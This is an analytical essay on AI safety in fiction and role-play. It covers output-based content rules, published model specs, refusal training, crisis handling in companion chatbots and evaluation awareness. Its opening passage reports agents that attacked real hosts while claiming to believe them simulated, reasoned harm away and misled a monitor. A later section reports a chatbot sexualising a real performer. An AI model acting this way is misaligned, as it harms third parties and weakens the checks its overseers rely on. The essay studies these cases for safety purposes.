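Some evidence still supports the July explanation. Opus 4.7 stopped when an operator told it that it had no permission, and Mythos 5 abandoned its route when it learned for certain that the host was real. An agent that did not care at all would have carried on. But a false belief excuses an agent only if it took reasonable care to check that belief. Opus 4.7 almost never asked whose system it was attacking. Mythos 5 never tested its surroundings systematically, even when it was searching for cryptocurrency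 to pay for a phone number, which would be unusual in a security exercise.

For Mythos 5, biased reasoning fits better, because so many of its errors pointed the same way. Its answers also depended on things unrelated to the evidence. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it usually changed its estimate rather than its plan. In 56% of these cases it said it was certain that everything was simulated, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

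This doesn't show that Mythos 5 secretly knew its surroundings were real. Anthropic used a tool that briefly describes a model's internal activations in words to examine the 234 actions where Mythos 5 had explicitly referred to a simulation. For 44 of them, the description contained some sign that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's descriptions can include fabricated details. Biased reasoning also need not involve a lie, since a person can reason badly towards a convenient conclusion without noticing.

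Stronger signs that the environment was real changed what Mythos 5 said much more than what it did, which is evidence that it was indifferent to whether its actions had real effects. It also remarked in five places that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. These remarks are less damning because none came while it was considering a harmful action, and it can be reasonable to note that a step works in both settings. In UK AISI's replays, the models that attacked considered harm to real people or systems explicitly in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. The other runs contained no explicit reasoning about harm that could have been biased.

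If Mythos 5 had been completely indifferent to real-world harm, it probably would not have put so much effort into arguing that its targets were fake, or searched for a simulated route when the real one was closed. It seems more likely that it gave the harm some weight, but too little to outweigh the task unless the harm was certain, and that its reasoning then made the harm look less certain than it was. That would also explain why many small clarifications failed where one flat statement succeeded, since the clarifications left it room to argue.

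The motive to complete the task is inferred from the direction of the errors, and Järviniemi and colleagues say that such motives are difficult to analyse. But one of Anthropic's experiments supports the inference. Researchers changed the research model's instructions so that it could end the exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason for thinking a fault had made the task impossible. In every replay, it gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone, so it never had to decide whether the rest of the internet was real. In Caillois's account, a player can leave a game by calling out "I give up". The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to leave the exercise eight times, but the exercise continued because the command was broken.

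## Rules that judge the output and not the story around it

The agents in these tests had to work out whether a target was real, and often did it badly. A chat model writing fiction has an easier task in one respect, because any help it could give a burglar is in the text it is about to send. One group of proposals therefore asks the model to set the story aside and judge what a reader could do with the passage if it appeared outside the novel.

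Rules can judge the output alone because a fictional frame changes what words mean to the people who share it, but not what a reader can do with them. This is also practical, since the model usually can't find out whether it is writing for a novelist or a burglar. If a passage would be useless to a burglar, the model can write it without proof that the user is a novelist. But it should refuse to write one that would help someone poison a city, even though nearly everyone who asks is writing a thriller.

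To apply the test, the model has to ignore who is speaking, look for anything in the passage that would still work in real life, and estimate how much that would help someone cause harm.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, and that the new version groups its guidance around five values. One is minimising harm, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what the model does. Burglary is a foreseeable consequence of a good burglary manual, even when a fictional character narrates it.

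*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions of the spec and finds that the red lines and the ranking of instructions are essentially the same as before. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts hard rules, called root rules, at the top of that ranking and guidelines at the bottom. Context alone can override a guideline. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear. Truthfulness is a stronger default, which only an explicit instruction can override. A request to play a liar presumably counts as one, so the model can tell lies in that role, but it shouldn't start inventing facts just because a conversation has begun to sound like a tall story.

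In this scheme, a story can relax any rule that its user could relax by asking, but no others. The 2025 text also gives no authority to quoted material or the model's own earlier messages, and bars them from influencing how the model interprets higher-ranking rules. So if a thief has explained his methods in each of thirty chapters, those chapters do not authorize the model to have him do so in the next.

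The same text says that the model plays only one participant in a conversation, the assistant, so the rules for the assistant also cover any character it takes on. (The new version calls the model "GPT", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.) This makes OpenAI's intent clear, but a trained model may still follow some of those rules less reliably when it stops writing in the assistant's voice.

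The red lines forbid using OpenAI's models to facilitate severe harms, including violence, terrorism, child abuse and the creation of biological or nuclear weapons. The word "facilitate" matters to novelists because a war novel can depict a massacre without facilitating one.

An earlier version of the Model Spec sorted dangerous content more finely. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a "prohibited" class, which contained only sexual content involving minors, and a "restricted" class, which included hazardous information and sensitive personal data. The model could transform restricted content that a user had supplied, but not prohibited content. This makes sense if restricted content does harm through what a reader learns from it, because someone who already has a text usually gains little from a tidier copy, but prohibited content is wrong to produce even when nobody learns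 anything from it.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends its models to have. The document says it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes how Claude behaves. Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses the constitution's principles during training to criticise and revise its own responses. The constitution emphasises helpfulness but also contains hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a biological attack.

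Both companies therefore set a few limits that no story can remove. They differ more in how they guide the model in all other cases. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. In the locksmith example, a model that follows the Spec should work out which rules apply and whether the novelist can override them. Claude should presumably rely more on what someone with its intended character would be willing to write.

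Outsiders can check rules more easily than character. OpenAI, for example, publishes test scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's statements as it can with a small number of prompts. Good character might cope better with a story that no rule anticipated. But if declining to help burglars is a trait of Claude's default persona, a long role-play could weaken the character Anthropic is relying on, which is a reason to back it up with fixed limits.

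Fixed limits still require judgement. "Meaningful help" is a matter of degree, and a thriller can name a disease without helping anyone spread it. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of OpenAI's document is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so the model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. The locksmith's speech would be more instructive than a request to build a bomb.

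The red lines and the test of what a text would do outside the story don't cover every harm in role-play. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe rules from December 2025 under which the model should refuse violent or sexualised immersive role-play with users aged 13 to 17. These rules depend on the user's age as well as on what the text contains.

### Rewarding a safe answer that is also useful

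A model must be trained to follow a written rule. For the locksmith's speech, the best answer is somewhere between full compliance and refusal. OpenAI's *safe-completion* training, developed by Yuan and colleagues, rewards the best answer that stays within the safety rules.

The training has two stages. The model first learns from examples in which it reasons about the written policy before answering. It then produces answers and receives a reward for each. The reward is lower for unsafe answers, especially when the potential harm is more severe. It is higher for answers that help the user directly or indirectly, for instance by suggesting a safe alternative.

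A simplified reward of this kind multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \times s$$

Here *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* is how safe it is. In an invented example, a version of the locksmith's speech with a full working procedure scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, so its reward is 0.2. A curt refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. A frightening speech with no usable steps might score 0.9 and 1, so its reward would be 0.9. Training would push the model towards the third answer. If the speech were about a nerve agent, the full procedure's safety score and reward would both be close to zero, however well the model wrote it.

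The outcome depends on the person or system that gives the scores. A grader who thinks technical accuracy makes a thriller good will give the safe speech a low score for helpfulness, and one who considers menace itself unsafe will teach the model to write timid burglars.

Yuan and colleagues compared safe completion with refusal training in controlled experiments, and compared GPT-5, which used safe completion, with the older o3. Safe completion was safer on *dual-use* requests, which have both harmless and harmful uses, and much more helpful overall. When GPT-5 did fail, the harm was less severe. The controlled experiments are better evidence, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. But a question about fireworks is a simpler dual-use request than a chapter of a novel, in which the dangerous part may be two sentences long. OpenAI adopted safe completion as the Spec's style of refusal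 in September 2025.

Models still need to refuse some requests clearly. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes making these refusals more constructive by adjusting the model's activations while it writes. The model would still decline to explain how a character made a nerve agent, but it would also give a reason and suggest an alternative. That could be more useful to a novelist than a stock apology, especially if the alternative is about her scene.

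### Classifiers that read the answer

Training makes good answers more likely but doesn't guarantee them, so developers add classifiers. A classifier can read the request, the answer or both, and for fiction there is a good argument for reading the answer. Someone who wants help with a burglary can surround the request with almost any story, but an answer that helps him has to contain steps that work. This makes the answer harder to disguise than the request, although an unusual format can still hide the steps.

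An answer often makes no sense on its own. "Yes, but use the smaller one" could be about a cake tin or something dangerous. The classifier therefore has to be given the conversation as well, including the story that the rule was meant to exclude. Mythos 5's talk of simulation misled Anthropic's monitor in much the same way. Comparing verdicts with and without the story might help here too, but it would take more computation and would have to be tested on fiction.

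False alarms are the other difficulty. As a hypothetical example, suppose a million people ask for crime scenes and 100 of the answers contain dangerous steps. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones would stop 95 dangerous answers and about 1,000 harmless ones. Roughly ten out of every eleven writers it interrupted would have done nothing wrong. Even a very accurate classifier can't avoid this when harmless crime scenes are so much more common than dangerous ones.

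Whether a rule is worth having if it blocks some legitimate fiction depends on the harm it prevents. Interrupting a thousand novelists is justified if it prevents a biological attack, but hard to justify if it only withholds a description of lock-picking. Anthropic makes false alarms less disruptive by switching a blocked conversation to a weaker model, which can still write a convincing burglar character.

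### What the locksmith can say

Suppose the novelist asks again for the speech in the stranger's kitchen. A good answer might have the locksmith already making tea when the homeowner comes downstairs. "I locked it again behind me," he says. "You get all sorts round here at night." She tries the front door, and it is locked. He has wiped the table where he put his bag. He asks whether she always keeps the spare key in the blue jug, because he found it too late to save himself the trouble.

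The reader learns that he is expert, tidy and pleased with himself. The scene conveys his skill through its results, his calm and the homeowner's fear. It doesn't mention which tools he used, in what order, what he felt for, or what was wrong with her lock. A burglar who read the passage on its own would learn only that people keep keys in jugs.

If the novelist says this is too vague, the model can add details that readers notice but burglars can't use, such as how long the job took, the cold in the character's fingers, the lorry that made him stop, or an old injury that makes the work harder. It can also ask what the scene is for. Her answer would be little evidence of her honesty, but it would help the model choose details, since a scene in which he is showing off needs different ones from a scene in which he is ashamed.

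The model should not be too strict here either. Picking a lock gives little uplift, so the model can use the ordinary vocabulary of the trade and let the character speak with some authority. If he were a chemist making a nerve agent, the model should leave out far more, and the scene could be just as frightening. It might describe the chemist's dread of his own gloves, or the way he stops taking his daughter's calls. The model should include less technical detail as the possible harm increases, but it can keep the drama.

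### Harmless pieces that add up

The test works best on a self-contained passage. A long novel may contain many technical remarks that are too minor to matter individually but together describe a method, and a model that judges each reply separately will approve them all.

Judging all the output so far, instead of only the latest reply, works only if the model still has the earlier parts. According to OpenAI's 2025 text, ChatGPT may cut a very long conversation down to its newest and most relevant parts, so the model may no longer have chapter two when it writes chapter thirty. A user can also open a new conversation. Monitoring across conversations can catch some of what the model misses, but it reduces privacy and creates more chances to misunderstand an honest writer.

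The new Model Spec includes a section on how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what people want. This history could help or hurt a crime writer. It might show that she has been working on the same book for months, or it might look like an unhealthy interest in locks, alarms and when her neighbours are away. Mowshowitz reads the guidance as telling the model to adjust to such context without overgeneralising from it, which is sensible but hard to do.

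The model should probably keep rough track of what the whole text enables, and become more careful only when the parts begin to fit together. Most novels never get near that point, because a plot needs technical details in different places and for different reasons.

### A villain who persuades

Suppose the novelist wants a speech by a demagogue who turns a town against its immigrants. The speech contains no instructions, but someone could copy it, change the name of the town and read it at a real rally. Any good speech for this villain looks dangerous if we judge it only by what it might do outside the story.

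Refusing to write the demagogue's speech would be a serious loss to fiction. If the speech couldn't persuade anyone, readers would not understand why the crowd follows him, and they would come away thinking that only fools fall for such people. Writing it would also give real demagogues little help, because they have always had plenty of speeches.

A better boundary may come from OpenAI's red lines, which rule out using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. A novel that needs a villain's speech has no use for forty versions of it, adapted to the worries of different groups of voters in a real constituency. If a user asks for those, the model can reasonably treat the text as meant for use outside the book, even if every version is written as the villain's speech.

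The model can also tie the speech to its scene. It can give the demagogue a grievance from the plot, let a heckler interrupt, and show a shopkeeper in the crowd deciding not to meet her neighbour's eye. This makes the chapter better and the speech harder to reuse, but the protection is limited because anyone can delete these details.

### Depictions that are wrong in themselves

Asking what a text would enable can't be the only rule, because it misses the main objection to sexual stories involving children. OpenAI dealt with this by prohibiting all such content.

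A rule about a category of output is easier to apply than a rule about consequences, because the model doesn't have to estimate who might read the text or what they might do. But a carelessly written rule can ban the subject as well as the depiction. A novelist must still be able to write about a woman who was abused as a child, what it did to her and how her family failed to notice. The rule forbids sexualising the child, which a serious novel about abuse doesn't need to do.

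Stories about real people are less clear-cut. A sexual story about a colleague uses a real person without her permission, but so does a satire about a president, and most people think satire should be free to do so. OpenAI's commitment to protecting people's privacy applies more clearly to the colleague's private life than to the president's public conduct. Cases in between, such as a short story about a local councillor's divorce, require judgement.

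### When nobody can tell how much a text would help

All of this assumes the model can estimate uplift, and often it can't. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, what will happen to its answer later or what safeguards exist elsewhere. A sentence that is trivial to a chemist might be the one piece of information an amateur was missing. Experts disagree about such cases, and a model has to decide them within a few seconds.

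The error matters much more for some subjects than for others. Suppose the model estimates that a passage about locks would lead to one extra burglary per million readers, and the true figure is ten. The extra burglaries are regrettable, but people can recover from them, and the passage may have given other readers pleasure. The same mistake about a weapon that could kill thousands would be a catastrophe that no amount of pleasure could make up for.

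This is the best argument for having fixed limits in a few areas and judgement elsewhere. A fixed limit will sometimes block a harmless scene because it ignores evidence that the scene is harmless. But the model doesn't have to be right about uplift every time, and a user is less able to talk it into an exception with a good story. In areas where mistakes are tolerable, fixed limits would make books worse for no benefit.

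### What it costs writers

In principle, judging the output should be good for fiction, because a story can be full of gore, cruelty and menace and still give a reader nothing to misuse. OpenAI's own example of an unwelcome response is a model that lectures someone about ethics when they ask for a business plan for a tobacco company. A writer who asks for a convincing murderer deserves an answer without a lecture at least as much.

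An average rate of wrongful refusal can hide a problem that affects only a few users. Suppose one user in a hundred writes dark fiction, and a model wrongly refuses a fifth of their requests and nobody else's. If everyone sends the same number of requests, the overall rate is only 0.2%, but those writers would find the model close to unusable. Developers therefore need to measure wrongful refusals of harmless fiction separately, using test scenes as long and unpleasant as those novelists write.

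Novelcrafter, which makes software for novelists, roughly compares models by subject in its *NSFW Model Testing Details*. For scenes of bullying, it rated GPT-5.5 "Uncensored" at both low and medium intensity. Claude Opus 4.6 was rated "Uncensored" at low intensity and "Guidance" at medium, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.1 were rated "Avoidance" at both. These are a vendor's labels, not refusal rates, and newer models have since replaced some of those tested. But the differences suggest that avoiding such scenes is the developer's choice and that safety doesn't require it. A bullying scene teaches no technique that people couldn't see in a playground, so avoiding it limits the writer and protects no one, unless the user is a child or the victim is a real classmate.

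## Keeping track of the fiction during a conversation

A second approach is for the model to keep track, throughout the conversation, of which frame is active, who is speaking, and what has crossed between the story and ordinary life. This is meant for cases where asking what a text could do outside the story won't help much. For example, a user might type, "Some mornings she can't see why she'd get up." The line teaches nobody anything dangerous. If it describes a character, the model can answer it as drama, but if the user means herself, the same answer could be cruel.

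### What goes into the account

The frame is usually clear at the start because the user proposes a game, but it can change later without anyone saying so. A scene between a mother and daughter may turn into a rehearsal for a real phone call, and the user will then want to know whether her lines would work on her actual mother.

A user can speak in more than one role within a single message. Suppose a user writes: "'Get out of my house,' she says. (Could he be less smug? Also, I have to stop at ten.)" In Fine's terms, the order comes from the character, the request for less smugness from the player, and the need to stop at ten from the person. The model can reply as its character or as the assistant, and the user needs to be able to tell which.

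The last part of the account records what has crossed the boundary between the story and real life. A real person's name may have entered the story, or the user may have given her own troubles to a character, as happens in bleed. Things can also leave the story, such as a decision the user says she will act on tomorrow.

A developer could have the model write this account as a private note and reread it before every reply. Rereading matters because Mythos 5's reminder about scope lost much of its effect within a few turns. The note should record evidence as well as conclusions. A note containing only "the user is fine" could preserve a mistake, as happened when Mythos 5 called a real maintainer a "persona" in its summary.

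### The locksmith and Mrs Hale

Suppose a user asks the model to play the locksmith while she plays Mrs Hale, a retired headmistress and an only child, who finds him in her kitchen. They agree that the scene can be frightening, that nobody will get hurt, and that typing "pause" will stop it.

Mrs Hale orders him out, and he pours her some tea. She tells him he is her first visitor since her husband's funeral. "I wondered," he says. "Two cups on the rack, and one of them's dusty." The scene is sad, but the sadness is the character's, so the model should stay in role.

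Then Mrs Hale says that she sleeps badly and that some mornings she can't see the point of getting up. A widow in a story might well say this, and so might a user in trouble. The model can keep playing but stop adding pressure, for example by having the locksmith put down his bag and let her talk.

In the next message, Mrs Hale says she hasn't opened her post since she lost her job in March, and that her sister has stopped ringing. But the character retired years ago and has no sister. The user may be describing their own life, and because these details come straight after a line about not wanting to get up, the AI has good reason to step out of the role-play.

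The model should drop the locksmith's voice completely, because if the locksmith asks, her answer could be another line of dialogue. It could write: "I'm stepping out of the story for a moment. Mrs Hale is retired and has no sister, so I wondered whether some of that was about you. How are you doing?" This explains why the model is asking and doesn't diagnose anything.

If she says she was talking about herself, the model should stay out of the story and ask plainly whether she is thinking about suicide. If she is, or isn't sure, it should give her a crisis line number and help her think of someone she could contact now. If she says she forgot Mrs Hale's background, the model can believe her, ask whether she wants to keep the sister, and go back to the tea.

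| Point in the scene | Who seems to be speaking | What has crossed the boundary | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dusty cup | Mrs Hale | Nothing | Stays in role |
| No point in getting up | Probably Mrs Hale | Perhaps the user's mood | Stays in role and eases the pressure |
| The lost job and the sister | Probably the user | Facts that don't fit Mrs Hale | Steps out and asks |
| "Yes, that was me" | The user | Her own trouble | Stays out and offers help |
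| Return to the kitchen | Mrs Hale | The user's earlier answer, kept in the note | Resumes where they agreed |

Role-play should resume only when the user asks. The model can remind her where they stopped, offer to leave out anything she doesn't want, and mark the return with a phrase such as "Back in the kitchen". If she still seems to be in danger, it shouldn't resume the scene just because she wants to change the subject. Once the danger has passed, she may want a story for relief, and a gentler one would probably be better for her.

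### How people stop a game

Role-players have spent years working out how to keep track of the fiction together. Before play, a group can agree on "lines and veils", a technique from the game designer Ron Edwards. A line keeps a subject out of the game, while a veil lets it happen offstage, like a film scene that fades to black.

Players may need to stop a game in an emergency. Koljonen (2020), in *Larp Safety Design Fundamentals*, recalls that players in Finland used the English word "hold", which nobody would say by accident in a game played in Finnish or Swedish. Everyone within earshot repeats the stop word, and play halts until they have dealt with the emergency. For smaller problems, Big Bad Con's *Safety Cards* distinguishes "cut", which halts the game for a discussion, from "brake", which players use to ask the others not to make the scene any more intense. The model was in effect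 braking when the locksmith put down his bag.

The best-known tool at gaming tables is the X-Card, an index card with an X drawn on it. Stavropoulos explains in *Safety Tools for Simulations and Role-Playing Games* that anyone can tap it to remove something from the game without giving a reason. The reasons vary widely. One player who was trying to quit smoking tapped it after a character lit a cigarette. Another group used it when someone introduced funny elves into a realistic horror game.

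The person in trouble has to give these signals, whereas another player starts the OK Check-In. Gnome Stew's *Are You Crying for Real or Just Pretending* describes it as a hand gesture that one player offers and the other returns, to show either that all is well or that they need help out of character. The check-in closely resembles the question about Mrs Hale's sister.

People also need to be able to leave. Koljonen argues that leaving should have no social consequences for the player or the character, and that nobody should press for the reason. At *Conscience*, a Spanish larp inspired by *Westworld*, players of androids could say "battery low" and leave, which gave the other players an explanation that fitted the story. After a larp, players often hold a *debriefing*, an out-of-character conversation about what happened and how it affected them.

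Responsibility for using these tools has shifted over time. *Rhetorics and mechanics of player safety in the Nordic-American larp discourse* (Mochocki, 2020) describes an early approach in which players and organisers looked after anyone who signalled a need for help. By around 2016, the discussion had moved towards finding out people's limits in advance and respecting them rather than testing them. A chat product that offers a stop button and does nothing more until the user presses it is still using the early approach.

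### Where the tools fail

Haarman (2025) writes in *Special Issue on Consent in Analog Role-Playing Games* that safety tools are becoming mainstream, although it is still unknown whether they can limit harm. A game may go well without them or badly with all of them, so players' confidence in a tool is weak evidence that it works.

Limits agreed beforehand can fail because people don't know what they will mind, or because they describe their limits ambiguously. Stavropoulos tells of a player who asked for no non-consensual sex in a comedy game, then had her own character attempt a sexual assault. She had meant only that it shouldn't happen to her character. A model that stored her request as a blanket ban would have been right to stop her, but one that relied on her behaviour might have inferred that she had changed her mind.

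Stavropoulos says the X-Card may encourage more intense play because people feel they have a way out, though he has rarely seen this happen. He warns players not to use it to push boundaries, and not to defend themselves by saying "but you didn't use the X-Card". A company could make the same bad excuse by pointing to a stop button that a distressed user never pressed.

Removing the content can also be the wrong response. Stavropoulos once acted out turbulence on a plane, and a player reacted in a way that suggested an old trauma. The group stopped the game and helped the player. He says it may be too late for editing in such a case. Haarman describes someone who found the X-Card itself distressing, because its rule against asking questions resembled the way abusers silence people. A model that responded to the lost job by cheerfully moving the scene to a sunny beach would make a similar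 mistake, because it would remove the dark material from the scene but leave the user to deal with it alone.

Players may also put up with a bad game because they want so much to play. Haarman discusses a study of online posts in which players tolerated gamemasters whose behaviour they hated, partly because they thought they had few other chances to play. A lonely person with one chatbot to talk to might be in a similar position, so a user's repeated return is poor evidence that the role-play is doing them good.

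### A partner who cannot see

In a tabletop role-playing game, people notice when someone goes quiet or pushes back their chair. A text model receives only what the user types and perhaps how long they took. There are also no other players, who might notice what a gamemaster misses.

A stop word carries over well to role-play with an AI. The developer can have ordinary software watch for it, or provide a button, so that stopping doesn't depend on a model that is playing a villain. The word should work as reliably after five hours as after five minutes. Koljonen thinks that a safety mechanism people haven't practised is worse than none, because it makes them feel safer than they are. A stop word that fails once the opening messages drop out of the model's context would be worse than none for the same reason.

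The developer can also test it with the user at the start. Stavropoulos often uses the X-Card on himself early in a game, perhaps after describing a gory fight, to show that using it is no big deal. A model could pause once in the first few minutes to ask whether the tone is right, which would make a later pause seem less like an accusation.

Limits agreed beforehand may work better with a model than with people, since software can add them to the model's prompt before every reply. The right to leave also applies to role-play with a model, and it restricts how the character may behave. A companion character who pleads with the user not to log off puts social pressure on them to stay, even though the character is invented.

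The OK Check-In is the most useful of these tools for a model that can't see its partner, because it relies on asking rather than observing, though it still depends on an honest answer. A user who feels ashamed may say "it's only the character", using the story as an alibi. The model should normally accept this but keep track of the exchange, so that it can ask again if more details from the user's life appear in Mrs Hale's.

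Debriefing carries over least well to conversations with a model. The model can ask what the user made of the scene, but many users will close the window without answering. Haarman also notes that a debriefing is unlikely to work if one participant has no interest in the others' experience. A model can easily sound interested, but it is hard to say whether it is.

### Checking without leaving the role

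Stepping out of the fiction is fairly drastic, so it would be useful if a model could also examine itself while staying in role. MD-Shield, a defence published in 2026 in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics, has the model do this, much as a human gamemaster watches the players' faces while speaking as a monster. A model playing the locksmith could make him kinder, or have him change the subject before he explained his tools, and the user might never notice that the model had made a decision.

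Self-examination can help only if the model acts on what it finds, and the models that Qin and colleagues tested as villains often noted a risk and went ahead anyway. An alternative is to give the account to a second model that can interrupt the first. This takes more computation, but the second model isn't playing a character that it has to maintain.

Either design has to be judged on role fidelity as well as safety, since a model could pass every safety test by playing every villain as kind. This is already a problem. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models play characters of varying morality and found that models with strong safety training were particularly bad at playing villains. A model's general ability as a chatbot was a poor predictor of how well it played them.

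Making a villain secretly helpful spoils the story without protecting anyone. If the locksmith keeps asking Mrs Hale whether she feels comfortable with him there, he stops being frightening, and the user still doesn't know whether the model is concerned about her. It would be better for both the story and the user if the model stepped out of the fiction for one message and then went back to playing a menacing burglar.

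If there is only slight cause for concern, the model can ease the pressure inside the story without saying so. But when the user herself may be in danger, she should know that she is talking to the assistant, because she might reasonably answer a question differently if a fictional burglar asked it.

### What the companion laws require

*Companion* products are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, often with a character who remembers them from one day to the next. New York and California passed laws on these products in 2025.

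New York's law requires companies to notify users that they aren't communicating with a human. The notice is required at the start of an interaction, but only once a day, and must be repeated at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Companies must also have a protocol for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and for referring that user to a crisis service.

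California's SB 243 requires a chatbot company to tell users that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled into thinking it's human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that it isn't human. The company must also have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service.

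The reminders would not have helped the woman playing Mrs Hale, because her scene might last twenty minutes and she never thought the locksmith was human. A timed notice may help someone who has lost track of how long they have been talking, but it appears regardless of what is happening in the conversation.

The crisis protocols are more relevant, and they raise the same difficulty as the kitchen scene. The user types every line her character speaks, so a detector that didn't account for the fiction would flag her as suicidal whenever her character was. If it treated everything said in character as fiction, it would miss a user who expresses her own suicidal thoughts through the character. The laws leave companies to work out how to tell these cases apart.

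SB 243 sensibly exempts a video game character that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A shopkeeper character who sells swords therefore doesn't need a crisis protocol. Calling a product a game isn't enough to qualify for the exemption.

### Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer and Google in October 2024. Her fourteen-year-old son had died by suicide that February after months of talking with chatbots, including one that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. Her complaint alleged that the role-play became romantic and sexual, and that in the last conversation the character urged him to come home to her. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court has ruled on whether the allegations were true.

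If the complaint is accurate, "come home" had two meanings. It is an ordinary line in a love story, so a model following only the story would have had no reason to avoid it. A model that also kept track of what the boy himself had said might have recognised that he could mean dying, and that it had to stop speaking as the character.

In August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old sued OpenAI. 404 Media reported their claim that ChatGPT had encouraged their son not to seek help in the months before he died. They also allege that some of the harmful information came in answers that treated his questions as being for a story. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death in its November reply to the court. Fiction was allegedly a reason given for a question in this case, which is a different failure from the one in Garcia's complaint, where the boy was allegedly in a long romance with a character.

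In both cases the families describe months of conversation. The most important evidence may therefore be a change visible only across many messages, which a system that looks for a single turning point would miss.

### When the character is a real person

A role-play can put someone other than the user at risk. Cole (November 2026), in *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People*, reported on a test of Muse, Meta's chatbot, by the adult performer Vanniall. Some fans had told her they practised talking to her with chatbots. She pretended to be such a fan and asked Muse to play Vanniall at a convention.

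Muse at first rightly declined to play a Vanniall who never said no, and declined again when she suggested that it could infer her consent from her professional work. "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay," it replied. But it then created a "fictional" version who was indistinguishable from her. The role-play became sexually explicit, and the character agreed to every advance and escalated it. One scene closely resembled something that had recently happened to Vanniall at a real convention, where a drunk fan held on to her and let go only when she mentioned security.

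This is one person's test, so it doesn't show how often Muse does this, but it does show how a model can lose track of what is fictional. Muse treated the character as newly fictional when only the label had changed. The face, name or history that makes the character recognisable still identifies the same woman, and she hasn't agreed to anything. If Muse had tracked who the character represents outside the conversation, the answer would have been the same before and after the change.

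The fan's stated purpose made it worse. He wanted to practise for a meeting, and people use what they take from a rehearsal. Someone who rehearses confronting an abusive parent gains some courage, but a fan who practises on a woman who agrees to everything may come away with a false idea of what the real woman will accept. If a model helps a nervous fan rehearse, the character should be an invented performer who is friendly, busy and able to say no.

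Stereogum reported that Meta had used the names and likenesses of celebrities, including Taylor Swift and Selena Gomez, for dozens of flirtatious chatbots. A famous woman is a fair subject for satire, which comments on her publicly, but these chatbots offered users a private imitation of her company. A rule for role-play could therefore allow a comic sketch about a singer but prohibit the model from playing her as the user's girlfriend.

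### Asking too often and noticing too late

Every proposal to step out has to set a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a worrying line is really about the user, *m* the cost of missing real distress, and *c* the cost of interrupting someone who is only playing. Asking is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{c}{m + c}$$

If missing real distress is 50 times as bad as a needless interruption, the model should interrupt once the chance of real distress exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. On those invented figures, it should arguably have asked Mrs Hale's player about herself one message earlier, when Mrs Hale couldn't see the point of getting up.

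Interruptions do more harm as they accumulate. Suppose someone writes a bleak drama over 200 messages, and one message in ten reaches the threshold. The model would interrupt her 20 times. By the fourth, she would be typing "it's the character" without reading the question, so her answer would be worthless if she were ever speaking for herself. The model should therefore take her earlier replies into account. If she has explained that the play is about a suicidal man, another despairing speech from him is weak evidence about her, but a sudden mention of her own job would still be strong evidence.

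Even personal details don't always mean that a user has stopped writing fiction. Many people deliberately give characters their own illness, divorce or grief, and some find that writing this way helps. A model that stepped out of the story whenever it recognised the user's life would interrupt these people. It could instead ask the user once whether the story draws on her own experience and how she would like it to handle that, and then let her keep writing.

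A private note about a user's state of mind is also sensitive information, especially if a companion app company keeps it for months. Developers could delete the note when the session ends, but then the model would start each session with no memory of the last one.

That would make slow change very hard to see. Each message in a long role-play may be only slightly darker than the one before, so the model needs to compare the latest message with the start of the conversation as well as with the previous message. The model itself may also be changing. The models that Lu and colleagues studied moved away from their assistant persona in conversations that resembled therapy. A model that has drifted into the part of a devoted lover is badly placed to judge whether the romance has gone too far, which is another reason to have a separate model keep track of the fiction.

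Companion users pose a further difficulty because many of them speak as themselves to an invented character, so the answer to "who is speaking?" is the same on the hundredth day as on the first. The story's effects on the user's real life are better evidence. A user might mention that he skipped football to talk to his companion, then that he has stopped going, and some weeks later that his friends no longer ask him to come. None of these remarks would set off a crisis detector, and the character could easily answer each one by saying how glad she is to have him to herself.

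## Acting when it is unclear whether the surroundings are real

A chat model that can't tell whether Mrs Hale or the user lost her job can stop and ask. An agent testing a building's electronic locks at three in the morning may have nobody to ask, but must still decide whether to send the next command. That decision would be much easier if the agent could reliably tell a replica from a real control system.

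### How well models recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Needham and colleagues first measured it systematically in 2025. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham's team used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and nine leading models scored up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

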